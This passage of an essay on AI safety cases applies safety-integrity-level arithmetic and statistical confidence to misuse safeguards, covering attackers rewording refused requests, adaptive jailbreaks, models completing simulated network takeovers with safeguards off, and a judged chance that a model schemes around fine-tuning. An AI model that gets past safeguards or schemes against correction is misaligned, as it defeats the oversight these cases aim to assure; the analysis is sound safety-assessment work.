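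ISO 26262, the standard for automotive electronics, has levels from A (lowest) to D (highest). In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) matches them very roughly to one failure in a million hours for A, one in 10 million for B and C, and one in 100 million for D. He admits that reducing the levels to failure rates oversimplifies the standards. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

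They also give two limits from the British nuclear industry for harm to people rather than equipment faults. The risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

All of these figures describe how often something fails or how often somebody dies. They don't measure an assessor's confidence that a system achieves them. A PFD of 0.01 means that the function works 99% of the time, but an assessor may be more or less than 99% confident in that figure. Lundteigen adds that calculated failure probabilities leave out some types of failure and rest on uncertain data and models, so there is still doubt about a SIL-certified system that its PFD doesn't reflect.

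### From a tolerable risk to a SIL

To assign a SIL, engineers estimate how often the dangerous event would happen without the safety function, then divide that frequency by the frequency they can tolerate. The result is the risk reduction factor, and the PFD they need is one divided by that factor.

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every 5 years, but the company tolerates this only once every 10,000 years, so the frequency must fall by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function would need a PFD below 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band. The company could also combine a function with a PFD of 0.01 (SIL 2, because a value on the border between two levels gets the stricter one) with a separate safety system that fails 5% of the time. Together they give 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently,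 and the calculation includes no margin for uncertainty.

Process engineers often do this in a workshop method called layers of protection analysis. They list everything that could start an accident, multiply the frequency of each cause by the failure probability of every protective layer that would have to fail, and add up the results. They credit a plant's ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however well it has performed, because they don't accept that it could be more reliable than the minimum required of a purpose-built safety function. An AI developer might reasonably apply the same limit to a safeguard that nobody has designed and tested as a safety system, such as a model's general tendency to be polite and cautious.

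Car makers set their levels differently. As Lohn describes it, they judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could still control it. Only the worst rating on all three gives level D, and a one-step improvement in any of them lowers the level to C.

### Borrowing a tolerable risk

The first possible use of these figures is as the tolerable risk T in the calculation of required confidence. One problem is that the strictness of the target depends on which hours are counted. Suppose a developer adopts the aviation target of one catastrophe in a billion hours. If it counts the 8,760 hours a year that its service is online, the target allows a yearly probability of about 9 in a million, which is more than 200 times stricter than the 0.002 in the running example. If it counts hours of use, and customers use the model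 for 10 million hours a day, the same target allows between three and four catastrophes a year. Flight-hours suit aviation because a crash mainly harms the people on that flight, but hours spent chatting to a model have no similar link to the number of people at risk.

Limits on individual risk have a similar problem. The nuclear limits protect people who live near a plant, who are a small part of the population, but an attack on a hospital network or the power grid can expose most of it. If everyone in a country of 70 million faced a 1 in a million risk of death each year, the expected toll would be 70 deaths a year. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it would be 7,000. A developer could therefore meet the individual limit with a system that no regulator would accept. These limits also don't cover financial losses, and the example concerns a billion-dollar loss.

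The offshore oil and gas practice of dividing a risk limit among causes transfers better. Companies often allow a facility to lose a main safety function, such as its escape routes or control room, no more than once in 10,000 years. Each single cause, such as a fire after a gas leak, often gets a stricter limit, typically once in 100,000 years. A regulator who allows 0.002 a year for all billion-dollar attacks could likewise divide that total among attacks on power companies, hospitals and banks. Otherwise a developer could use the full 0.002 in each part of the case.

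If that figure were a thousand times looser than the limits on comparable disasters in other industries, the regulator would owe the public an explanation.

### Treating safeguards as a safety function

SIL arithmetic fits a safeguard argument more naturally. Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring are meant to detect a danger and step in, as a shutdown system does. Suppose experts judge that, with no safeguards, a model would lead to a billion-dollar attack 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The regulator's limit is still 0.002 a year. The developer sets a tolerable rate of 0.0005 a year for its safeguards to meet and leaves the rest of the allowance for doubt about the claim. The risk reduction factor is 0.1/0.0005 = 200, so the safeguards need a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band.

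This assumes one demand for each attack. A tank doesn't try again after the valve closes, but an attacker who gets a refusal rewords the request. If every try is a separate demand and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The safeguards would then let through about 0.039 attacks a year, nearly 80 times the developer's target and 20 times the regulator's limit. The table shows how quickly retries reduce the protection.

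| Tries per attacker | Chance of at least one success at a PFD of 0.005 | PFD per try needed to keep that chance at 0.5% | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.00005 | SIL 4 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.000005 | Beyond SIL 4 |

According to Lundteigen, some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and run a function that reliable. When the calculated requirement exceeds SIL 4, engineers change the design. The equivalent for an AI developer is to stop relying on refusals alone and limit the number of tries an attacker gets, for instance by banning an account after ten suspicious requests, which helps only if the attacker can't open more accounts.

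Real attempts are not independent, so 39% could be too high or too low. If a filter reliably catches a certain kind of request, 100 rewordings may do no better than one, and 39% is too high. But attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Once somebody publishes a working method, the PFD for everyone who copies it is close to 1.

A more useful definition of a demand is a whole campaign, meaning everything one determined group does with a stated amount of time, skill and money and a stated number of accounts. A PFD of 0.005 then means that the group gets the help it wants in at most 1 campaign in 200. Testers can try to measure this by running their own campaigns, but they would need a great many to support a figure that low.

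The choice of column matters too, because the same target gives SIL 2 in the per-demand column and SIL 3 in the per-hour column. The per-demand figures apply only below one demand a year. Campaigns capable of a billion dollars of damage might be that rare, but people probe a popular model's safeguards every day. If attackers are always ready to exploit a failure, the rate of dangerous safeguard failures must not exceed the tolerable rate of harm. A tolerable rate of 0.0005 a year is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is in the SIL 3 band.

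Frequent use also makes lenient hourly targets hard to meet. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the loosest of the numbered aviation targets. A classifier that screens ten prompts a second would need the same accuracy to meet that target.

Suppose the developer solves all this and shows on paper that its safeguards achieve a PFD of 0.005 per campaign. It still needs to know how confident an assessor must be in that claim. If the claim is false and the safeguards do nothing, the risk returns to 0.1 a year, and the formula for required confidence gives about 98.5%. That figure depends on the regulator's limit and the risk if the claim is false, as well as the claimed risk of 0.0005 from the SIL calculation.

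### Matching the work to the severity

Standards also use SILs to set how much work a safety function needs. Lundteigen explains that an engineer can't tell from a failure probability which programming language to use or how to review the code, whereas a SIL comes with requirements on design, software, procedures and tools. For software written from scratch, for example, IEC 61508 highly recommends certified tools at every level, but computer-aided checks of error-prone parts of the language only at SIL 3 and 4. The manufacturer ABB lets engineers program one of its safety controllers with a type of flow chart up to SIL 2, but not at SIL 3.

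An AI regulator could grade safety cases in the same way. If the worst plausible misuse would cost $10 million, testing by the company's own staff might be enough. If it would cost $1 billion, the regulator might require two outside teams, several months of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and an assessor who can order more tests. Nobody would have to claim to know a precise failure rate, and a developer would know before training a model roughly what releasing it would require.

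After a plant opens, operators must still log failures, recalculate the PFD, and test the function more often if it performs worse than its SIL requires. They also need other protection while a function is out of service. An AI developer could similarly retest its safeguards every week and restrict access whenever its monitoring is down. Lundteigen cautions that more frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment but doesn't make it more reliable.

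Nobody knows how much each activity reduces the risk of AI misuse, which weakens this third use. A second outside team helps, but there are no data on whether it halves the chance of missing a jailbreak or barely changes it. A graded scheme can therefore set a minimum amount of work, but an assessor still has to judge how much confidence to place in the results.

### Capability levels and SILs

Feakins and colleagues suggest that two existing frameworks, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, are potential analogues of SILs. Although they note safety engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs, they think equivalent standards for frontier AI could make developers' safety processes and measurements clearer.

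The analogy between capability levels and SILs is weaker than it looks, because a capability level grades the hazard rather than the protection against it. A model has the same capability level whether a developer offers it to 50 vetted security firms or to the public, but the protection required can differ. If unmitigated harm would occur at a rate of 0.001 a year among the firms and 0.1 a year among the public, a tolerable rate of 0.0005 a year requires a PFD of at most 0.5 for the firms, which is too weak to count as SIL 1, and at most 0.005 for the public.

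Anthropic's levels come closer to SILs, since its policy, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, maps particular capabilities to safety measures. But the policy doesn't derive from a tolerable risk how many attacks those measures can be allowed to let through. The car industry's method may be a better model. Under it, a capability level would be a rough guide to severity, and the developer would also have to judge how many people will attempt the attack and how well defenders could contain it.

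### Objections to the transfer

Many safety engineers would object to giving software a failure probability at all. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can count failures and predict future ones. A software fault is systematic, meaning it is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a triggering input arrives. Lohn quotes two standards on this point. MIL-STD-882E, for American military systems, describes finding the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best". According to DO-178C, for aircraft software, engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures.

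Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, reply that many AI systems are statistical models whose error rates can be estimated, so engineers should set aside part of the SIL's allowance for random failures to cover those errors. In the example, the developer might allot 0.004 of the 0.005 to a classifier's mistakes and 0.001 to outages. The reply depends on having data that represent the conditions of use. It is reasonable for ordinary customers, whose requests tomorrow will look much like today's, but much less convincing for attackers, who deliberately look for requests unlike anything in the test set.

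A long record without failures would not show that a model meets such a target either. Braband and Schäbe say that a system would need 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and that such records are hard to accumulate. A popular model could reach 300 million hours of use in a month, but almost none of those hours would test its safeguards, and the developer might not notice when they failed.

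Misuse safeguards also face attackers who adapt, unlike valves and brakes. The draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards. But it excludes the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from interfering with the system, and refers readers to separate cybersecurity standards. A developer who cites IEC 61508 to support its misuse safeguards is therefore using the standard outside its scope. The developer can still use a probability of failure on demand, provided it states which attackers and methods the figure covers and replaces the figure when a new method appears.

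Nobody knows the demand rate very well either. If the unmitigated rate of harm in the example were 1 a year instead of 0.1, the safeguards would need a PFD of 0.0005, or SIL 3. At 0.01 a year, they would need only 0.05, or SIL 1. Process engineers also have to estimate these rates, and many companies give them standard values based on expert judgement and operating experience. But there is far less experience of billion-dollar attacks carried out with AI than of industrial equipment failures. The developer can do the calculation for a range of rates and design for the highest credible one, so that the assessor can at least see how much the required PFD depends on the guessed rate.

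IEC 61508 seems an odd source of targets for AI, because it restricts the use of AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, report that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition, still current in July 2026, does not permit AI at all. Braband and Schäbe think the standard's entry on AI covers only AI that corrects faults in a running control system, not AI that performs the system's main task. On either of the two stricter readings, a developer could not claim that its AI classifier "meets SIL 2", even if the classifier achieved a PFD of 0.005.

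The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition of IEC 61508, so an assessor should check which edition is in force. The draft sorts AI software into classes, roughly by how well established safety methods can deal with it. It covers class I, but class II only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in connection with the hardware that runs the software.

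In June, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) still listed ISO 22440 as a draft, along with an aviation standard on AI planned for the end of the year. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has given car makers guidance since December 2024. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that developers cannot fully show that AI complies with conventional good practice and will need alternative safety arguments.

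These documents mainly concern AI in equipment such as vehicles and industrial plants, where the danger is that the AI makes a mistake. In a misuse case, the AI may cause harm by doing exactly what its user asks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) does cover one idea that carries over to misuse, the use of safety functions without AI to guard equipment that AI controls. Identity checks and limits on the number of requests are conventional software, so established methods suit them better than they suit a classifier that is itself a neural network.

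### A target and a duty to keep reducing risk

Another drawback of a failure target is that a developer may stop reducing risk once it reaches the target. British safety law deals with this through ALARP, the duty to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the nuclear industry, the duty applies between the two limits, from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in a million, below which nobody expects further reductions. Lundteigen notes that operators should expect to spend more near the upper limit.

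If better monitoring halved the remaining risk in the example, from 0.0005 to 0.00025 a year, it would save an expected $250,000 a year on a billion-dollar loss. If the monitoring costs $300,000 a year, the developer should buy it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it costs $25 million, the developer has a good argument for refusing. The regulator has to decide how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be "grossly" disproportionate.

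Reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) isn't enough on its own. A system for reading road signs that misses 1 stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost, and still be too dangerous to use in a self-driving car. Safety researchers who work on machine learning have therefore proposed that a safety case should argue both that the system meets a numerical failure target, with a stated level of confidence, and that the developer has reduced the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

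The two claims need different evidence. Tests on data that the developer has not used to build or improve the system support the first. Records of how the developer trained and improved the system support the second, especially if they show that the developer stopped only when further work was bringing little improvement. A clear specification and monitoring after release help with both. Keeping the claims separate prevents a developer from offering effort as a substitute for meeting the target.

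The proposal also pairs a target failure rate with a required level of confidence that the system meets it. In its example, a driverless warehouse vehicle has to recognise when a person is giving way to it. The target is to wrongly detect this signal in at most one of N cases, and the developer might have to keep the chance of wrongly confirming that the vehicle meets the target below 1 in 10,000. The researchers would set the 1 in 10,000 limit according to how critical the function is.

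For the cyber example, the first claim would be that at most 1 campaign in 200 gets past the safeguards, with at least 98.5% confidence. The second would be that no further safeguard is worth its cost, even after giving extra weight to safety. A developer that misses the regulator's limit can't justify the release by showing that better safeguards would be too expensive. The developer would miss it if the safeguards stopped only 95% of campaigns, because the remaining risk would be 0.005 a year, more than twice the limit.

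## Estimating confidence in individual claims

When a developer claims with 98.5% confidence that at most 1 campaign in 200 gets past its safeguards, the 98.5% comes from the leaf claims at the bottom of the safety case's argument. A few of these need no estimate. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model scored no higher than a stated baseline on a stated set of tasks. Once somebody has checked the scores, the claim follows from them and its probability is 1. The seven-day fragment's claim that the developer will take the system offline within a day is much harder to estimate, because doing so requires forecasting what executives will do when a shutdown is about to cost them money. Most claims about cyber misuse fall in between, with test results settling part of the question and judgement needed for the rest.

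### Weight of evidence

An assessor can be very confident in a claim even though the evidence has contributed nothing, because they may have believed the claim all along. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares belief before and after the evidence. Write P(C) for the probability of the claim before anyone sees the evidence and P(C|E) for the probability afterwards. Barrett and colleagues describe two measures of the difference:

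Keynes = log(P(C|E) / P(C))

Eells = P(C|E) − P(C)

The table applies them to invented figures, using logarithms to base 10.

| Belief before | Belief after | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 85% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

In the top row, an assessor who was undecided about the shutdown claim watches staff pass an unannounced emergency drill and becomes 90% confident. In the middle row, another assessor also ends at 90%, but the drill barely changed their confidence. It comes mostly from a good opinion of the company's managers, which the safety case should justify. The bottom row gets the highest Keynes score because the probability rose fivefold, yet the claim is still almost certainly false. An assessor therefore needs to look at the final probability as well as the change.

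Bloomfield and Rushby don't give a cut-off at which evidence becomes weighty enough on either measure. Barrett and colleagues presume this is because the right value depends on the system and its risks. Whoever judges the case has to choose a cut-off, preferably before seeing the evidence.

An assessor can use the same reasoning to estimate how much a second piece of evidence should raise confidence. Suppose one test has left the assessor 80% confident in a claim, and a second test would have a 95% chance of a good result if the claim were true. If the second test would also have a 70% chance of a good result if the claim were false, a good result raises confidence only to about 84%. If that chance is only 20%, a good result raises confidence to 95%. A developer therefore gains little from a second test that misses the same problems as the first. In the seven-day fragment, Barrett and colleagues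 imagine detecting novel attacks both by scanning criminal chat groups and by pooling reports from companies' security teams. The second source adds most if it finds attacks that never come up in the chat groups.

In Assurance 2.0, when a defeater has become a minor residual doubt, assessors leave it out when weighing the evidence and decide separately whether to accept it. In the fragment, the probability given to the evidence for one-day detection would then reflect whether monitoring notices novel attacks, but not the doubt about how quickly it does so. Anyone who used that figure as the probability of detection within one day would be overconfident.

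### How many clean trials a claim needs

When the evidence is a series of tests, statistics can supply part of the answer. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence c that the failure probability is below p, the developer needs enough clean trials that a safeguard exactly as bad as p would very probably have failed at least once:

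(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 16 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To meet its own target of at most 1 successful campaign in 200, at 98.5% confidence, the developer needs 838 test campaigns with no successes. If each campaign occupied a skilled team for two weeks, one team would need 32 years. A test plan that tolerates one success needs about 1,230 campaigns. The developer has to fix the plan in advance, because a team that may keep testing until the figures look good can eventually pass a bad safeguard. Evidence from a small number of trials is much weaker than it may seem. If staff pass ten emergency drills out of ten, the company has shown only that the protocol fails less than about 26% of the time, and this result applies only to drills.

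In this statistical sense, 95% confidence means that a safeguard with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials. A safety case uses "confidence" to mean a degree of belief, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. An assessor who initially thinks it equally likely that the safeguard never fails and that it fails once in 1,000 trials should be about 95% sure, after 2,995 clean trials, that it never fails. A more sceptical assessor, who began with only a 10% belief that it never fails, should end at about 69% after seeing the same results.

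### Ten runs on a cyber range

Published tests of hacking ability use far fewer trials than this. In The Last Ones, a test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

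AISI's May article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 3 completions in 10 runs, while Anterola and colleagues report 2 in 10. Anterola and colleagues list OpenAI's system card for the model among their sources, so the two figures may describe different sets of runs. AISI's figure seems the better one to use because AISI built the range and ran its own tests. The intervals below are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard choice for small samples. Each gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result.

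| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals allow for error in both directions. A developer who only wants to show that the rate is low can use a one-sided bound, which is about 26% for 0 successes in 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success probability as below 0.05, but ten failures aren't enough to support that figure, and AISI would have needed 59 in a row.

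There are also too few attempts to rank the models by completions alone. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still lead by 6 completions to 3, or by more, about 18% of the time by chance. AISI has other reasons to think it improved, since the later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never solved it. Counting completed steps also helps compare models, because it distinguishes a model that gets halfway every time from one that never starts.

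Anterola and colleagues propose that a model has crossed a line on this range when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval exceeds zero. They chose an interval so that the outcome would not depend on a single noisy draw. But their rule is equivalent to requiring at least one success, however many runs there are, because any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in 10 runs gives 0.25%, and one in 1,000 gives about 0.0025%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100, so a developer who wanted to avoid triggering it would prefer fewer runs. Requiring the lower end to be at least 5% would avoid this problem. The disagreement about GPT-5.5 would then matter, because 3 successes in 10 runs would meet the threshold but 2 would not.

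A rule based on the lower end is also unsuited to a safety case, because it detects models that have proved dangerous. A developer making an inability argument has to show that the rate is low. That depends on the upper end, which is still high after ten failed runs.

The Last Ones has become too easy for newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Succeeding in all 12 runs puts the true success rate at 74% or more, and succeeding in all 11 puts it at 72% or more. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,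 so these figures count heavily against an inability argument but don't show how well the safeguards of the released versions would hold.

### What more runs cannot fix

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $500,000, which a large developer could easily afford, so money is not the main reason leaf claims about hacking are uncertain.

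Three thousand runs on one network would measure the model's success rate on that network very precisely, but would provide little evidence about its success rate on others. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud identity services, real users or security team. A router error also let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The statistical formulas require a random sample of the situations that matter, and nobody has a list of the world's networks and attackers to sample from. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) make this argument about image classifiers in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. Testers choose images that are easy to find or fill quotas for each category, so the error rates they calculate can be badly wrong for the images a system will process in use. Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had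 gathered the new images in the same way as the old. Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem. The problem is probably worse for hacking tests, because there are far fewer of them. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

Past incidents are also a skewed sample. A developer might support its claim of one-day detection by citing 59 novel attacks that its monitoring caught within a day. That record can't include the attacks that nobody noticed, which are the ones the claim is about.

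A model's test results depend on how much computation it is given. Testers set a limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and a model that hits the limit fails the task. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but did not always solve the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A developer who tested only with the limit could have recorded a weakness that an attacker would overcome by paying for more tokens.

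In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI studied this effect across seven sets of tasks. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to make progress and the later Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Newer models generally gain more from large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget understates the abilities of each generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against tokens used. A developer could then write the budget into the leaf claim ("succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs at 100 million tokens") and add a side-claim that attackers will not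 use more, though this side-claim would be hard to defend at current prices.

Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. According to Help Net Security, AISI accepts that better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve on its Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The cyber template's claim is about that help. A model that fails ten times on its own might still help a moderately skilled person complete the two steps where they would otherwise have given up.

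A rough calculation shows why this doubt can't be tested away with more of the same runs. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If they did, the results justify 95% confidence in the inability claim. If they didn't, the assessor thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Overall confidence is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

As the number of runs grows, the 0.95 approaches 1 and overall confidence approaches 0.90. To get above 0.90, the developer has to raise the 80%, for example by letting outside experts try to do better than its own team.

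### Attackers who adapt, and the older limits on testing

The formula for clean trials assumes a fixed failure probability, but a safeguard's failure probability changes as attackers learn and share methods. A thousand clean trials against the attack methods used in March are weak evidence of how the safeguard will perform in June. The model can also change, as Mythos Preview did between two versions a few weeks apart. A leaf claim based on tests therefore needs to include the test date and the exact version of the model.

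Even without adaptation, testing has limits that are well established in software engineering. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a system that has run for some time without failing. If its failure rate is constant and we have no other information about it, the system has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. More generally, after t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s).

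This result is discouraging for safeguards. If a team has spent 500 hours looking for a way past a model's refusals and found none, the chance that attackers will also find none in their first 500 hours is about 50%. Attackers on a popular model might spend 50,000 hours in the first month, with about a 1% chance of finding nothing. For a 90% chance that they find nothing in those 50,000 hours, the developer would need to have tested the model for 450,000 hours without finding a way past its refusals. A developer with other good evidence could start from a more favourable belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up for the missing tests when the target is extremely low.

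Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing at 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the alternative of combining several moderately reliable versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication requires independent failures, and showing independence at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of a refusal system, a classifier and an account monitor faces the same objection.

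Testing is still an option for the more modest targets in the running example. But a leaf claim with a failure probability far below 1 in 1,000 can't rest on test counts alone, so it must also rely on somebody's judgement.

### Fifty simulated experts

The usual way to collect expert judgement carefully is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the human experts with a language model, partly because human assessors vary so much that a second panel might give a quite different answer.

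One study used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or specialist in regulatory policy. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, with the model's randomness setting turned up to encourage a spread of views. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, each copy received a summary of the answers and made a new estimate, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

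Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions all appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, so it could not have learned the outcomes. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the Metaculus forecasts came from just before each question closed and could draw on months of later news. The panel's members also tended to disagree more on the questions that the panel got wrong, although the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

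They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template, running the whole process ten times for each.

| Defeater | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives against shutdowns | 67% |
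| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

Standard deviations across the ten runs were between 4 and 7 points. Barrett and colleagues note that the template is unfinished and that further work would probably remove or reduce most of these defeaters. If the current figures were accurate, the safety case would fail. For example, a 67% chance that commercial incentives stop the developer from shutting the system down would limit confidence in the one-day shutdown claim to at most 33%.

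### Whether repeatable answers are accurate

Barrett and colleagues see the small spread between runs as an advantage, and it does help an outside assessor check the developer's working. But repeatable results can still be wrong. The 50 simulated experts are all the same model with the same training data, and giving a copy the job title of economist doesn't give it an economist's knowledge. If the model is wrong about how companies behave in an emergency, all 50 copies probably share the error, and running the process ten times will reproduce it each time. The weighting may make this worse, since it favours copies that don't change their answers, whether or not those answers were right in the first place.

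The Metaculus test is evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't transfer easily to the defeaters. A hundred questions is a small sample for measuring calibration. If they were split into ten groups of ten, chance alone would typically shift the share of events that happened in each group by 10 to 16 percentage points. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without showing much insight. A forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happened, but those answers wouldn't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

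The bigger difference is that Metaculus questions have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, while "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has neither, so no future event will show whether 69% was a good estimate. Seven of the eight answers lie within 11 points of one another, even though the defeaters concern things as different as datasets, incentives and secrecy, possibly because the panel was rating how reasonable each worry sounded. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model with old information, so the experiment is poor evidence, in either direction, about how well a 2026 model would do. A developer who wanted to use a current model would have to test it on questions about cyber incidents that happened after its training.

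Human panels on AI-enabled hacking are scarce. Anterola and colleagues draw on a separate study that included a human Delphi for only one of its nine attack scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Because nothing closer was available, they use success probabilities from that scenario as a placeholder for the takeover of a whole corporate network. They describe their model's inputs as illustrative and want them replaced with structured expert estimates.

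Human experts share blind spots too, but they can know things that no model has read, such as how a particular company's on-call team behaved during the last outage. Their disagreements can also be informative. Among the 12 experts Bloomfield and colleagues consulted, the three doubters were the most useful for an assessor to question, and a process that aims for consensus and then averages might have hidden them.

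Expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts in this field, though. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. One missed prediction doesn't prove that forecasters are bad, since events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. But AISI underestimated the models each time, despite having better access to them than almost anyone outside the companies, so an assessor should be wary of a leaf claim that depends on attackers' tools staying weak for another year.

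Developers could make such judgements easier to check by asking questions whose answers can later be verified. A developer that wants to know whether incentives discourage shutdowns could ask its panel for the probability that the on-call team will take the model offline within 24 hours in an unannounced drill before the end of March, and then hold the drill. After 20 or 30 such questions, an assessor could use the panel's track record, whether the panel is human or simulated, to help decide how far to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check.

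## Combining the estimates into confidence in the whole case

Once an assessor has a probability for every leaf claim, they must combine them into one for the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two rules for this in Assurance 2.0, and Barrett and colleagues tried both on the seven-day fragment. The results were very low, partly because the example figures were weak and partly because the arithmetic is more conservative than necessary.

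### Two rules for premises that must all be true

In a sound step, the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore take confidence in the parent to be the probability that all of these premises are true. For two premises A and B, that is

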